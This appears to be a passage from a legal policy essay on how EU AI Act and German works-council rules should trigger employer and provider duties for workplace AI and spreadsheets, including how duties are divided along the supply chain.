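Under the German labour court's Excel decision, the works council has a say in the use of a standard spreadsheet for staff data. The EU AI Act does not apply to the same spreadsheet, because it defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and an ordinary spreadsheet only applies its user's formulas. If the employer switches on a built-in AI assistant, that assistant is an AI system, but the high-risk duties apply only if it also meets the intended-purpose test.

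Neither answer is entirely satisfactory. A holiday calendar in Excel hardly needs negotiation, but an employer can give each of 300 employees points for age, absences and sales, sort the column and dismiss the bottom 40 without using any AI. The functional trigger identifies this case best, because it depends on whether the spreadsheet is used to decide something important. A legislature would have to drop the requirement that the system be AI to cover this case, at least for duties that protect employees from automated selection. A framework agreement with the works council could cover holiday calendars in a single paragraph.

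### Dividing the duties between provider and deployer

A combined trigger needs facts from two parties, since the provider knows what the system can do and the deployer knows what people do with it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four principles for dividing duties along the supply chain. A party should bear a duty if it controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefits from the system or has the means to prevent the harm. Teichmann calls the last principle "capability", which here refers to the company's resources, such as expertise and computers, rather than the AI's abilities.

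Under these principles, the meeting assistant's provider must disclose what the product can do, including functions it does not advertise. The provider should also test the lock and announce updates that affect monitoring. The employer should choose the settings, inform staff, keep the usage log and supervise any ratings. Teichmann divides responsibility for accuracy in a similar way: the developer discloses the model's known limits, the company that builds it into a product tests it for the product's task, and the deployer watches how it performs in practice.

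The principles can conflict, which Teichmann plays down when he says that his framework overburdens nobody. A twelve-person firm that ranks applicants with a chatbot benefits from the ranking and controls it, but cannot test the chatbot for bias. The provider can, but it may not know that the firm is hiring. The best solution is probably for the provider to test the chatbot on sample applications and publish the results, and for the firm to check whether its own shortlist looks reasonable. A provider that forbids using the chatbot for hiring would object to testing it for that use, but the objection is weak if the provider knows that many customers rank applicants anyway.

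Employers most need this cooperation when they turn a system into a high-risk one, but the AI Act lets the original provider opt out of helping them in that case. The employer might try to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The opt-out does not expressly cover that paragraph, but a court may hesitate to use Article 25(4) to restore a duty that another paragraph removes. A small customer also has little power to make a large software company sign such an agreement.

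A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring every provider to describe its system's monitoring and evaluation functions, regardless of which uses its terms exclude. The description would take a few pages, and the provider already has the information. Teichmann recommends standard contract clauses that would also require providers to tell their customers about newly discovered risks. These clauses would most help small firms, which can't negotiate their own.

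A provider cannot describe every risk its model poses. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate what happens once another company connects the model to its own tools and data. The deployer therefore needs a duty to report back to the provider. This division of duties fails when only the developer uses the model, because provider and deployer are then the same company and there is no contract partner to question it. An outside auditor or inspector has to do so instead.

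### Objections to combining triggers

Companies already struggle with a single trigger, as the Bertelsmann interviews showed, and a second test could require a second legal opinion. The added burden depends on which test comes first. Under the two-step design, most employers would only have to find out whether a system records what named people do. The presumption is more complicated because every employer whose system has the ability would have to prepare a defence, which is a good reason to reserve it for rare abilities.

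Each combination also creates new boundaries that the parties might dispute, such as when use begins, which evidence rebuts a presumption or what counts as consequential work. Pure triggers lead to similar disputes, such as those over "intended purpose" and "meant to monitor". A light duty at least lowers the stakes of the first dispute, since an unnecessary notice costs the employer €500. It also improves the evidence for later disputes, because the logs will exist by then.

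The jump from a €500 duty to a €50,000 one could lead managers to read the assistant's ratings but never mention them in an appraisal, so that the employer could deny having used them. The law can make this harder by starting the heavier duty when a manager requests a rating instead of when a decision is based on it, because the log records the request but not the rating's influence on the manager's judgment. This rule would also apply to a manager who asked once out of curiosity, so the law might let the employer avoid any further duty by deleting the result and telling the person concerned.

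Employers can also come to treat light duties as a formality. If an authority checks 20 of the 400 notices each year, an employer can expect an inspection once in 20 years. Works councils are better placed to spot a false notice because their members use the same software every day, but many workplaces have no works council. In those workplaces, the two-step design would depend on individual employees being able to see the notice, compare it with what the system does and complain without risking their jobs.
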